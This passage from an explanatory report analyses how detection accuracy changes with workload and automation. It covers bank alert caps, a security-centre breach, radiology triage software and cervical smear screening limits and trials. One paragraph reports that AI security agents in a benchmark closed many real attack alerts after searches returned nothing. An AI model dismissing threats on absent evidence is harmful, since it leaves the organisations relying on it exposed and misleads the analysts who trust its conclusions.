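| Centre drops them | 25% | 22.1% | 0.18% |
| None left | 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

If software acts on unchecked alerts, the centre catches fewer attacks as analysts check more alerts, because analysts can only dismiss alerts and they wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real attacks. If the centre drops unchecked alerts, it catches far more attacks as analysts check more. When analysts check every alert, both rules give the same result, because the centre acts only if both the software and a person flag an event, like a breast screening programme that recalls a woman only when both readers do.

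In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, each extra alert checked at random has the same average effect as the one before. If misses and false alarms have fixed costs, the best policy is therefore to check either nothing or as much as possible, not some amount in between, as they conclude. Checking everything prevents about 1,330 false alarms but causes about 20 attacks to be missed, or 68 false alarms prevented for each missed attack. Leaving aside analysts' pay, this is worthwhile unless a missed attack costs more than 68 times as much as a false alarm, and a serious attack easily might. A middle amount could be best if analysts became less accurate as they checked more, but the model holds their accuracy constant.

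### Ranking alerts by risk

Analysts would catch more attacks by checking the highest-scoring alerts than by picking alerts at random. If the detectors' scores fit the simple signal-detection model, their hit and false-alarm rates imply a d′ of about 3.2, and the 192 highest-scoring alerts, 12% of the total, would include 146 of the 200 attacks. By checking only those alerts, the centre would catch 66% of attacks, compared with 11% if it picked alerts at random.

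If software acted on the unchecked alerts, the centre should check the lowest-scoring alerts first. It would then catch about 98% of attacks and act on 12.4% of harmless events. If it started with the highest-scoring alerts, it would catch 91% of attacks and act on 13.9% of harmless events, both worse than with random checking. Analysts would spend their time on alerts that were mostly real and wrongly dismiss about 15 attacks, while the software would act on nearly all the false alarms.

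Faster checking helps much less than good ranking. If analysts cut their time per alert by a third, they could check 18% of alerts instead of 12%. If they chose those alerts at random and dropped the rest, the centre would catch only 16% of attacks, even if the analysts stayed as accurate as before. A manager who wants the same staff to catch more attacks should therefore look at how alerts are ranked before trying to speed up checking.

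### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

An organisation that checks only the top of a ranked list is in effect making its detector's criterion stricter to limit alerts to the number its staff can check. U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, did this for years when looking for money laundering.

The bank's software scored accounts each month and raised alerts on those with the highest scores, up to a fixed number. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), the software's vendor had recommended using a fixed number, and the bank cut it from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also capped alerts from the six busiest of 22 additional rules for spotting suspicious transactions. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators. An employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked was increasingly "based solely on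 staffing levels".

From 2007 the bank tested the caps on those rules by having investigators review a sample of alerts from just below the cut-off. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that in the year to November 2011, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions led to a suspicious activity report, which banks must file with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency. The Justice Department gives a range of 30% to 80% for the same tests. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-offs, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept most of the caps until 2014.

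A sensible cut-off would fall where another check is hardly worth an investigator's time, and an alert with a one-in-two chance of leading to a report is well worth checking. But the 50% applies only to alerts just below the cut-off, not to everything the bank suppressed. A consultant later estimated that a monthly limit of 1,000 alerts instead of 500, from April 2006 to December 2008, would have produced 561 more reports from up to 16,500 more alerts, or about one report for every 29. When the bank went back over old transactions, it generated 24,179 new alerts and filed 2,121 late reports, or one for every 11. The FinCEN document ties 987 of the late reports, on transactions worth over $220 million, to the caps. These reviews covered only a few six-month periods, so the full number was higher.

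Besides the caps, the bank used a 90-day rule to avoid work. Once an account had triggered an alert, it could not trigger another from the additional rules for 90 days, however suspicious it looked. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers, perhaps including some duplicates, had triggered alerts and that the bank had examined fewer than 100.

FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million, which the bank could satisfy by paying $70 million to the Treasury if its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, also paid what it owed in a settlement with prosecutors. That settlement was for $528 million, less a credit for a $75 million penalty from the bank's main regulator. These amounts overlap, and U.S. Bancorp (2018) put the total across all agencies at $613 million. The penalties also covered other failures, such as unmonitored Western Union transfers, so they don't show how much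 the bank was penalized for the caps alone. FinCEN had already told banks that it considered caps based on staffing reckless. It later announced a $450,000 fine against the bank's former chief operational risk officer.

### Missed alerts in security operations

Many security centres now rank alerts too. In risk-based alerting, described in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), software combines related alerts and passes them to an analyst only if the combined risk is high. An alert from a server that controls logins across the company counts for more than one from an ordinary computer. One centre reported that its true-positive rate rose from 7% to 33%, another that its false-positive rate fell from 78% to 48%, and a third that it had 80% fewer alerts. These figures are self-reported, and the rates probably describe the share of alerts that turned out to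 be real or false. If so, analysts wasted less time, but the rates don't measure how many attacks scored too low to reach them.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a 2023 attack in which hackers stole the personal information of 6.6 million people, according to the regulator's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). Security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but took 58 hours to isolate the employee's computer.

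The attackers gained control of an administrator's account about four and a half hours after breaking in, so a response within the hour would have come first. The regulator's full decision, the ICO's *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*, finds it more likely than not that the delay led to the theft, though Capita's poor protection of administrator accounts also helped the attackers. It also cites an estimate by the security vendor CrowdStrike that attackers take just under two hours on average to move from the first computer to another.

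Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts. Daily alerts that March were 22% above the average for the period, and high-priority ones had doubled. But from November 2022 to March 2023 the centre met its one-hour target for at most 29% of high-priority alerts in any month, and it did worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. It is understood to have had one analyst per shift, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that sudden surges cause the most serious failures and proposes forecasting them so that centres can call in more analysts. Extra analysts during surges would not have been enough at Capita, because its staff could not keep up with ordinary volumes.

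Capita's software stopped the malicious process automatically, the company said, but only after the process had downloaded more attack tools. The operations centre could not isolate the computer without a person. Under the first rule in the cyber-defence model, software would have isolated it at once, but would also have cut off many employees who had done nothing wrong.

AI agents might instead do the checking. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), using 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. Agents using five common approaches closed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They often did so after a search returned nothing, although an empty result shows only that one search failed. The team, which includes a Google employee, also tested its own new design, in which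 one agent challenges another's proposed decision and a third judges between them. This design closed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people.

The new design missed 7 attack alerts and passed on about 12 harmless ones. The test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules, both for failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A centre that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about attacks that resemble normal activity. Only two of its alerts involved an attacker gaining greater privileges, the step that did so much damage at Capita.

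### Moving urgent cases up the queue

Even when staff eventually check every case, software can change who waits. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and kills more than 30% of untreated patients, so a delayed report can matter. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,252 CT scans for suspected clots at one American academic hospital. During the study period, the hospital introduced Aidoc software that moves scans it flags for a possible clot to the front of the queue. The researchers came from the FDA and the University of Chicago, and Aidoc took no part in the study.

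The first four rows of the table apply to patients who had a clot. The last row is calculated from the time between new scans (2.17 minutes in work hours, 3.19 at other times) and the average reading time of 6.15 minutes.

| | Work hours | Off-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to report before the software | 68.9 min | 44.8 min |
| Average time to report with the software | 46.7 min | 42.0 min |
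| Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |
| Saving predicted by a queue model with three radiologists | 29.6 min | 2.1 min |
| Share of three radiologists' time needed for reading | 94% | 64% |

Moving a scan to the front saves time only if there is a queue. When reading takes up 94% of the radiologists' time, a few slow cases can create a long queue, but at 64% a new scan seldom has to wait. In the model, adding a fourth radiologist during work hours would bring the time saved by reordering close to zero, because patients with clots would already get their reports quickly. The fourth radiologist would also shorten the wait for every other patient, which reordering can't do.

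The comparison of the two periods was not randomised, and the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible. The agreement with the model makes the result more believable. It may also explain why earlier studies disagreed: some found no clear saving, and one found a saving of 12 minutes.

False flags reduce the benefit because they put patients without clots ahead of patients with them. If the software flagged every scan, nobody would gain. The software's reported sensitivity is 90.6%, so it fails to flag about one in eleven scans that show a clot. Until a radiologist opens it, a missed scan waits behind every flagged scan that arrives. At this hospital the extra delay was probably tiny, because radiologists also read many scans that the software didn't analyse. The model's inputs imply that only about 1 scan in 200 in the queue received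 a flag. Moving each of those forward by half an hour delays the others by well under a minute on average. If one scan in ten received a flag and gained the same half hour, the others would wait more than three minutes longer on average.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a similar system across eight sites, using 117,063 scans and data supplied by the software's developer. Flagged scans moved to the top of the queue with an orange alert, while the others kept their place and got a grey marker. Yet the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis hardly changed, from 3.57 hours to 3.72, and for patients with clots it rose from 3.23 to 3.61. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after the scan was already open, too late to change its place in the queue. This measure also includes the wait for the scan itself, so it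 is less direct than the one Thompson and colleagues used.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. False alarms can reduce trust in a detector, but these radiologists rejected fewer positive results over time, from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped questioning them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent record of who was right when radiologist and software disagreed. The software had not flagged about 15% of the scans in which radiologists diagnosed a clot. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but the other patients depended on a radiologist searching the scan carefully despite the lack of a flag.

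## Cervical smear screening: workload limits tested against missed abnormalities

In the United States, federal rules limit how many cervical smears one person may screen in a day. The limit rose when software began to select the areas for screeners to examine. Researchers then asked people using the software to speed up step by step, while colleagues rechecked every slide. None of the breast screening trials tested faster reading in this way.

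A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of thousands of cells on a glass slide. A screener, or cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that could develop into cancer and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. The main grades are atypical cells, whose meaning is uncertain; low-grade abnormalities, which often clear up without treatment; and high-grade abnormalities, which are more likely to become cancer.

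### What the imaging systems do

American laboratories have mainly used two imaging systems: Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System, approved in 2003, and Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint GS, approved in 2008. The software scans each slide and picks the places, called fields of view, that are most likely to contain abnormal cells. ThinPrep picks 22 and FocalPoint picks 10.

The screener looks at each field. If all the fields seem normal, the screener can report the slide as negative without examining the rest of it. If any field contains something abnormal, the screener has to search the whole slide, called a full manual review.

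An abnormality can be missed because the software selected the wrong fields, or because the screener looked at the right field and dismissed it. Working faster affects only the second kind of miss. A hurried screener may look at each field too briefly, or may require stronger evidence before starting a full review, which takes several minutes.

### From 100 slides to 200

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratory errors were causing smear tests to miss many cervical cancers (cited in a presentation on workload limits by Birdsong, 2012). Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. Under the resulting rules, a person screening without software may examine at most 100 slides and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Gutierrez (2016) says in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the FDA, that this limit is based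 on expert consensus. Each laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a personal limit for every screener, based on that person's performance.

The FDA originally allowed screeners 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint. *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* (Faison, 2012) describes how the agency reached these figures. In the trials that led to approval, the researchers recorded the slides each screener completed and the hours they worked. They left out days of less than four hours and data from screeners whose accuracy had fallen. They took an hourly rate near the top of the range and multiplied it by eight, with no allowance for breaks.

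Nobody in the trials kept up those rates for a full day. According to a presentation by Elsheikh, a pathologist who led an American Society of Cytopathology task force on workload, the fastest ThinPrep screener averaged 230 slides per eight hours but worked only 4.2 hours a day, screening about 121 slides. The fastest FocalPoint screener averaged 172 per eight hours but worked 4.8 hours, screening about 104. At the one ThinPrep laboratory where people screened for nearly the whole day, the average was 109 slides.

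Faison considers the extrapolation acceptable for an upper limit, though not for setting everyday productivity. But a safety limit should mark the point after which accuracy is likely to fall, and these trials couldn't show whether people who were accurate for four hours would still be accurate in the eighth. Leaving out screeners whose accuracy fell also makes the limit a poor guide for the people most likely to need one.

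### How laboratories count a slide

The original instructions required laboratories to count each slide once, whether or not the screener had reviewed it in full. If half of a laboratory's slides needed full review, someone screening 200 slides would do 100 full reviews, which is a whole day's work under the manual limit. They would also check the fields on the other 100 slides.

In 2010 the FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* introduced a new method for counting the slides a screener reviews. A slide counts as half if the screener checks only the fields the automated system selects, as one if they review it manually without those fields, and as one and a half if they do both. The daily total may not exceed 100.

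Faison derives the weights from the earlier limits. ThinPrep screeners in the trial fully reviewed 22% of slides, so 200 slides would include 44 full reviews. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes and checking the fields takes *t* minutes, an eight-hour day gives

200*t* + 44 × 4.8 = 480,

so *t* is about 1.35 minutes. The FocalPoint figures, 170 slides with 31% fully reviewed, give almost the same answer. In units of 4.8 minutes, checking the fields is worth about 0.3 of a slide, and checking the fields and then the whole slide about 1.3. The FDA rounded these up to 0.5 and 1.5, to be simpler and safer.

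Under the 2010 method, the largest number of slides a person may screen with an imaging system is

100 ÷ (0.5 + share of slides fully reviewed).

| Share fully reviewed | Maximum slides per day |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| 15% | 154 |
| 22% (ThinPrep trial) | 139 |
| 31% (FocalPoint trial) | 123 |
| 50% | 100 |

The new count therefore lowered the maximum considerably for a laboratory with a typical share of full reviews. It also allows a screener who becomes less willing to do full reviews to handle more slides. The count is reasonable as a measure of time, but a screener who overlooks an abnormality uses less of the daily allowance than one who investigates it.

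The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 screeners. Gutierrez reports that the median time for a manual review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the legal limit implies. He proposed giving each screener personal weights, which the imaging system would calculate from that screener's work over the previous few weeks, perhaps within a range based on the CDC's data. If the weights depended only on speed, screeners who hurried would raise their own limits as far as that range allowed.

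### Seconds per field

A screener who reads 200 slides in eight hours has 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimates that handling and aligning the slide takes 48 of those seconds, and checking records and entering the result takes another 43. That leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, the same calculation gives 8.9 seconds per field.

The figure of 2.4 seconds per field is too high, because the calculation assumes eight hours without a break and no full reviews. Seven hours of screening would leave only 1.6 seconds per field, and full reviews would take most of that. Faison's 1.35 minutes (81 seconds) for checking the fields is less than the 91 seconds that Elsheikh allows for handling and records alone.

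The two estimates differ partly because the trials left out detailed record checks and the entry of results. Subtracting only the 48 seconds of handling from Faison's figure leaves 33 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per field. A full review may take less than 4.8 minutes once the slide is on the microscope, which would leave somewhat more time for the fields. But a laboratory where screeners do their own record-keeping could hardly reach the original limit without skipping some work.

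### Two experiments with a rising pace

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) describes an eight-week experiment with ThinPrep involving three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory. The researchers chose one slow, one average and one fast screener and relieved them of all other duties. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them to aim for about 15% more slides than in the previous three weeks, but told them this was an expectation, not a quota.

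The table combines the results for the three screeners. The last two rows are calculated from their individual figures.

| | Usual speed | As fast as felt safe | Asked for 15% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 103 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Slides fully reviewed | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

Elsheikh and colleagues report a slightly larger fall in abnormal calls, from 10.4% to 8.3%, and a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 that such a difference would arise by chance. Their summary table doesn't quite match the counts for the individual screeners, which add up to 267 abnormal slides out of 3,107 in the last phase. On those counts, the probability is about 1 in 60. A real decline is still likely, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

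Interviews after the experiment help explain the decline. The screeners said they had stopped looking just outside the fields, treated subtle changes as normal, and raised their threshold for calling cells atypical as they sped up. Two used timers to keep pace. The screeners also stopped discussing difficult slides with colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

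Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, also suggest that the screeners applied a stricter criterion. Among women whose cells they called atypical, the share with HPV rose from 48% to 59%. The published percentages imply that atypical calls in women with HPV fell only from 3.2% of all slides to 2.9%, while those in women without it fell from 3.5% to 2.0%. About four fifths of the drop in atypical calls was therefore in women unlikely to have serious disease. The faster pace may have led to less missed disease than the overall fall in abnormal calls suggests.

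The higher workload probably still led to more missed abnormalities. High-grade calls fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Colleagues who rechecked the slides found 11 missed abnormalities from the first phase and 21 from the last, which could also be chance. Elsheikh and colleagues tripled these counts because rechecking finds only about 30% of misses, and the difference then became statistically significant. But tripling the counts adds no evidence, because the recheck found only 32 misses.

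They also suggest that full reviews protect against misses, because the screener who cut them least had the smallest fall in abnormal calls. The other two screeners don't fit this pattern, since the one who cut full reviews by 25% made 13% fewer abnormal calls, while the one who cut them by 18% made 27% fewer.

Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three screeners using FocalPoint over six weeks. According to Elsheikh, the average rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, and time per slide fell from 5.5 minutes to 3.7. Screeners fully reviewed 19% of slides, down from 38%, and called 10.5% abnormal, down from 15.5%. Misses also rose, but the size of the increase is unclear because Elsheikh's presentation gives the figures as 1% and 6.9% while describing the increase as 60%.

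In both experiments, the screeners stayed within the federal limit even at their fastest. The 2010 counting method gives these approximate daily totals.

| | Slides per day | Total under the 2010 method |
|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep, usual speed | 88 | 66 |
| ThinPrep, fastest | 118 | 83 |
| FocalPoint, usual speed | 77 | 67 |
| FocalPoint, fastest | 114 | 79 |

The FocalPoint screeners handled 49% more slides, but their official workload rose by only about 17% because they did far fewer full reviews. A supervisor who checked only the official total would have seen a modest increase that stayed within the limit.

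Six screeners are too few to show how an average screener would respond. Elsheikh also took part in Levi's experiment, so the second result isn't fully independent of the first. Screeners might adapt with more time, but both experiments lasted only weeks and gave them little feedback. The faster phases came last in both, so tiredness or a change in the mix of slides could explain part of the decline. The Indianapolis screeners also knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful. Still, both experiments followed the same people as their pace changed, unlike most of the evidence on radiologists.

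### A limit, an expectation and a quota

The FDA's 2010 notice warns laboratories not to treat the daily maximum as a screener's expected output or as a performance target. Hologic (2021) repeats the warning in the instructions for its ThinPrep system.

A workload limit caps how many slides a screener reads, so a screener who finds several difficult slides can stop well short of it without penalty. A productivity target of the same size would require that screener to make up the lost time by reading other slides faster.

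Some laboratories set individual expectations instead of a fixed quota. In an article about the task force's recommendations, Elsheikh (2015) writes that these are not usually considered illegal, because they don't require everyone to complete a minimum number of slides every day. The FDA's warning against using the maximum itself as an expectation doesn't clearly cover a manager who asks a particular screener for 90 slides.

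The Indianapolis experiment suggests that this legal distinction may make little difference to staff. The researchers told the screeners that no minimum applied, but the screeners said they set themselves a quota and kept to it. They came to see getting through slides as their main task, thought less about patients and felt guilty about it. They didn't believe they could work at that speed routinely.

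In 2011, Elsheikh's task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day under the 2010 counting method, and several professional societies endorsed its recommendations. Individual screeners could exceed this average. If screeners fully review a fifth of slides, the limit allows 100 actual slides, since the 20 fully reviewed count as one and a half each and the other 80 count as half each. The limit lies between the usual and fastest workloads in both experiments.

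The task force also recommended that people screen smears for at most seven hours a day, with breaks away from the microscope, and said that future limits should not be based on extrapolated rates.

Another recommendation was that screeners fully review at least 15% of slides, or twice the share they call abnormal, whichever is larger. The fixed 15% makes it harder to gain speed by skipping full reviews. The second part works less well because the minimum falls when screeners miss abnormalities. In Levi's experiment, the minimum would have fallen from 31% at the usual speed to 21% at the fastest. Screeners fully reviewed only 19% of slides at the fastest speed, so checking against the rule would still have revealed the problem. In Indianapolis, screeners met the minimum in every phase, even as their abnormal calls declined.

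Elsheikh also presented a survey of 31 laboratories, which suggests that many were already working faster than the task force advised. Screeners using imaging systems averaged more than 100 actual slides a day in 42% of the laboratories outside hospitals and in none of the hospital laboratories. The survey covered only about 5% of American screeners, and few large commercial laboratories took part.

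### The same slides read with and without software

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), the largest trial of these systems, compared readings of the same slides with and without software. It covered 72,837 samples in Greater Manchester. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to manual reading alone. Screeners read the rest both manually and with an imaging system, either ThinPrep or FocalPoint, and the worse result determined the woman's care. Manual readers didn't know whether a slide would also be read with the software.

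The researchers measured sensitivity to moderate or severe precancer, or cancer, confirmed by examining tissue. Reading with the imaging systems was 92% as sensitive as manual reading (confidence interval 85% to 95%). Kitchener and colleagues give the absolute difference as 6.3 percentage points. With the software, specificity was very slightly better, and screeners could read an estimated 60% to 80% more slides a day.

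For every 100 cases of disease found by manual reading, screeners with the software would find about 92, in 56% to 63% of the time manual reading takes. They would therefore find roughly 47% to 66% more cases per working day. As with mammograms, missing more cases in order to read faster makes sense mainly for a service with a long backlog.

The software also saved little money. The total cost per case found was £2,892 with it and £2,838 without it. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that there were insufficient grounds to recommend the systems, and noted that screeners found the work more monotonous.

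In most of the missed cases, the fields that the software picked for the screeners contained abnormal cells. The screeners may have missed these cells because of haste, boredom or difficulty in judging cells out of context. The trial can't separate these causes because nobody varied how fast the screeners used the software.

FocalPoint could also save time without requiring screeners to read faster. It marked 22% of slides as needing no further review, and these contained only 3.1% of the cases of disease that the trial found. If this option had been used only for routine screening samples, it would have missed less than 1%.

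If all slides took equally long to read, clearing a fifth of them would lose about 1.4% of cases for every 10% of reading time saved, and less than 0.5% in routine screening. Reading every slide by fields lost about 2% for the same saving. On these figures, removing the safest slides lost fewer cases than reading every slide faster, for the same time saved.

### Why other studies favoured the software

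Several American studies found that imaging systems improved detection. In the ThinPrep approval trial, screeners using the software found more abnormalities when atypical cells were included in the count, but not significantly more low-grade or high-grade ones. *The Becton Dickinson FocalPoint GS Imaging System* (Wilbur, Black-Schaffer and colleagues, 2009) reported that screening with FocalPoint was more sensitive to important abnormalities than manual screening.

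Workload may explain some of the disagreement. A review by Renshaw and Elsheikh, which Elsheikh summarises, grouped studies of ThinPrep by the number of slides screened each day, counting every slide as one. Below 60 a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, screeners consistently found more high-grade abnormalities with the software than without it. Above 103, the advantage disappeared. These boundaries are rough because the studies came from laboratories with different staff and patients.

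The pace of manual screening also affects how well the software compares with it. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology* compares three large prospective trials. Where manual screeners worked less than six hours, read no more than 50 slides a day and spent at least six minutes on each, sensitivity with the software was 81% of theirs, with atypical cells counted as abnormal. Where manual screening had no such restrictions, sensitivity with the software was 107% of the manual figure.

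Low manual workloads may help to explain the Manchester result. PathologyOutlines, an online reference for pathologists, lists daily limits of 100 slides in the United States, 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the United Kingdom. If Manchester's manual screeners worked at about the British figure, they had far more time per slide than most American screeners. Those using the software would then have read 51 to 58 slides a day, which is low by American standards, but they still missed more abnormalities than the manual screeners. A laboratory therefore can't conclude from a moderate slide count alone that software is as accurate as the slower method it replaced.

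### Artificial intelligence and the half-slide count

In 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system, which uses deep learning to select cells from a digital image of the slide. The screener sees a gallery of about 30 small images beside a picture of the whole sample, and can examine the glass slide if uncertain. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* counts every digital review as half a slide, so a screener may complete 200 a day. Each full review with the older ThinPrep system added another whole slide to the count, but with Genius this happens only when the screener reviews the glass slide. In one of the FDA's examples, a screener completes 186 cases, six of them with a glass review, and stays within the limit.

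Hologic tested Genius at four laboratories. Teams of one screener and one pathologist judged 1,994 slides by microscope alone, then with the older ThinPrep imaging, then with Genius, with at least two weeks between reviews. The table gives their results for high-grade abnormalities and cancer, with d′ and the criterion (c) calculated from the published rates.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
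|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope alone | 74.0% | 97.2% | 2.55 | 0.63 |
| Older ThinPrep imaging | 77.9% | 96.6% | 2.59 | 0.53 |
| Genius | 81.5% | 94.8% | 2.52 | 0.37 |

Genius raised sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points over the microscope, but discriminability hardly changed. The teams mostly became more willing to call a slide high-grade, just as radiologists became more willing to recall women when they used the older mammography software. Sensitivity rose by 29 points at one laboratory, which accounted for 60 of the net gain of 64 correct readings, and fell by 10 points at another.

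The FDA also found almost no relationship between time per case and sensitivity among the 12 screeners, whose median times with Genius ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. But like the studies of fast and slow radiologists, this analysis compared different people working at their natural pace and didn't test what happens when the same person has to hurry. The screeners also didn't work on the study full time, so it does no more than the earlier trials to show whether accuracy would last through 200 cases a day.

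A large Dallas laboratory switched from the ThinPrep imaging system to Genius in August 2024. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* that average daily cases per screener rose 27%, from 74.5 to 94.7. One of the researchers works for Hologic.

Four new screeners, who worked only on smears, roughly doubled their output, but they would probably have sped up with experience anyway. Four experienced colleagues increased theirs by 5% to 17%. These gains may understate the benefit of Genius, because the experienced screeners had other duties and still did some work by microscope.

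As screening sped up, the share of cases called abnormal rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, the opposite of what happened in Indianapolis. Most of the increase was in atypical cells of uncertain meaning, and the researchers didn't check the results against biopsies. Screeners may have found more disease, or they may have become more willing to call a case abnormal, as the approval study suggests. Pathologists' reviews rose from 106 to 145 a day, so some of the work moved to them.

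Some evidence suggests that newer software can improve accuracy as well as speed. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in China in which four non-expert readers reached a sensitivity of 85.7% with deep learning and 71.3% without, with similar specificity. They also read much faster with deep learning. Higher sensitivity at similar specificity would mean that the readers were better at telling abnormal smears from normal ones, but expert screeners may have less to gain. *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025), by another team, reported that assistance cut reading time from 218 seconds to 30. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* warns that many studies in this field use old cases from a single centre.

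### Proposals in Britain and New York

In a model published in *BMJ Open* in 2026, British researchers estimated that reviewing and reporting a slide takes an average of 12.9 minutes by microscope and 4.0 minutes with Genius. For the 479,125 slides that English laboratories read in a year, Genius would save the health service 71,309 hours of staff time, a 69% reduction.

The model assumes that both methods are equally accurate, so it can't show whether the extra speed would lead to more misses. According to the Institute of Biomedical Science's position paper *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), the result depends most on the assumed review times. The model also leaves out much of the time and cost of scanning, training and changing over to the new system.

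The institute, a professional body for laboratory staff, considers the evidence strong enough for controlled use in the health service with independent evaluation. It wants laboratories to measure accuracy, referrals and biopsies as well as staff time. It also wants them to use any time saved for difficult cases, training and shorter waits instead of automatically cutting posts. Scotland has approved digital screening in principle, provided tests show it is no less accurate than the current method.

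Those tests are needed partly because the work has changed since the Manchester trial. British laboratories now test samples for HPV first and mainly examine cells from women who have the virus. Abnormal slides are therefore more common, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Neither the old trial's 8% loss nor the model's assumption of no loss is a safe guide to how screeners would perform with Genius.

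New York State has stricter rules than the federal government, but it has proposed relaxing them. A screener may currently examine up to 80 smear slides in an eight-hour day, and a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for someone with suitable experience and a documented record of accuracy. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (proposed revisions, August 2026) would raise the general maximum to 100 and delete the procedure for individual exceptions.

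The proposal keeps some protection against extrapolated speeds, because it counts only the hours spent examining slides. Someone who screened for seven hours could examine 87 slides, up from 70 under the current general limit. Directors would still have to set a personal limit for each screener and review it at least every six months against measures of accuracy. But screeners would no longer need special approval to examine more than 80 slides, so detecting a decline in accuracy would depend more on those routine reviews.

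## Measuring misses: why a rising miss rate can go unnoticed

Routine accuracy reviews, like those New York would rely on, are hard to do well because misses can take a long time to discover. A manager who asks readers for 20% more mammograms a day knows by the evening whether they managed it. But if they miss a cancer that day, the woman may find a lump a year later and go to a different hospital, and someone then has to connect her diagnosis with the old mammogram. An airport may never learn that an officer missed a knife, because the passenger who carried it will probably never tell anyone.

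False alarms show up within days or weeks, because each one takes up an appointment or a search. Misses can take much longer to show up, so a change that raises both throughput and misses can look like a success for years. The English breast screening programme counts interval cancers for 36 months, so its figures for women screened in December 2026 can't be complete before December 2029. Research can take even longer. A 2026 paper by Warren and colleagues used mammograms from 2016 so that three years of follow-up would end before the Covid pandemic.

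### How many cases a comparison needs

Even a complete count of misses varies by chance. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 30 of them with cancer, and her sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%. On average, she will miss seven or eight cancers a year instead of six. But a radiologist whose sensitivity stayed at 80% would miss eight or more in about one year out of four.

To compare two sensitivities, p₁ and p₂, each group must contain about

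n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

cases with a target. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices: a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. For a fall from 80% to 75%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090.

At a prevalence of 6 per 1,000, a group with 1,090 cancers has about 182,000 mammograms. One person reading 5,000 a year would take 36 years to finish the first group and another 36 to finish the second. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that readers handle between 3,500 and 11,000 a year. Even at 11,000, each group would take more than 16 years.

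The table applies the formula to one reader, an invented site and all of England, which screened 1.82 million women in 2018–19 according to the UK NSC's *The use of AI for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening*. The last column shows the smallest fall in sensitivity that a comparison of two single years would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| | Mammograms a year | Cancers at 6 per 1,000 | Time to screen 182,000 women | Detectable fall from 80% |
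|---|---|---|---|---|
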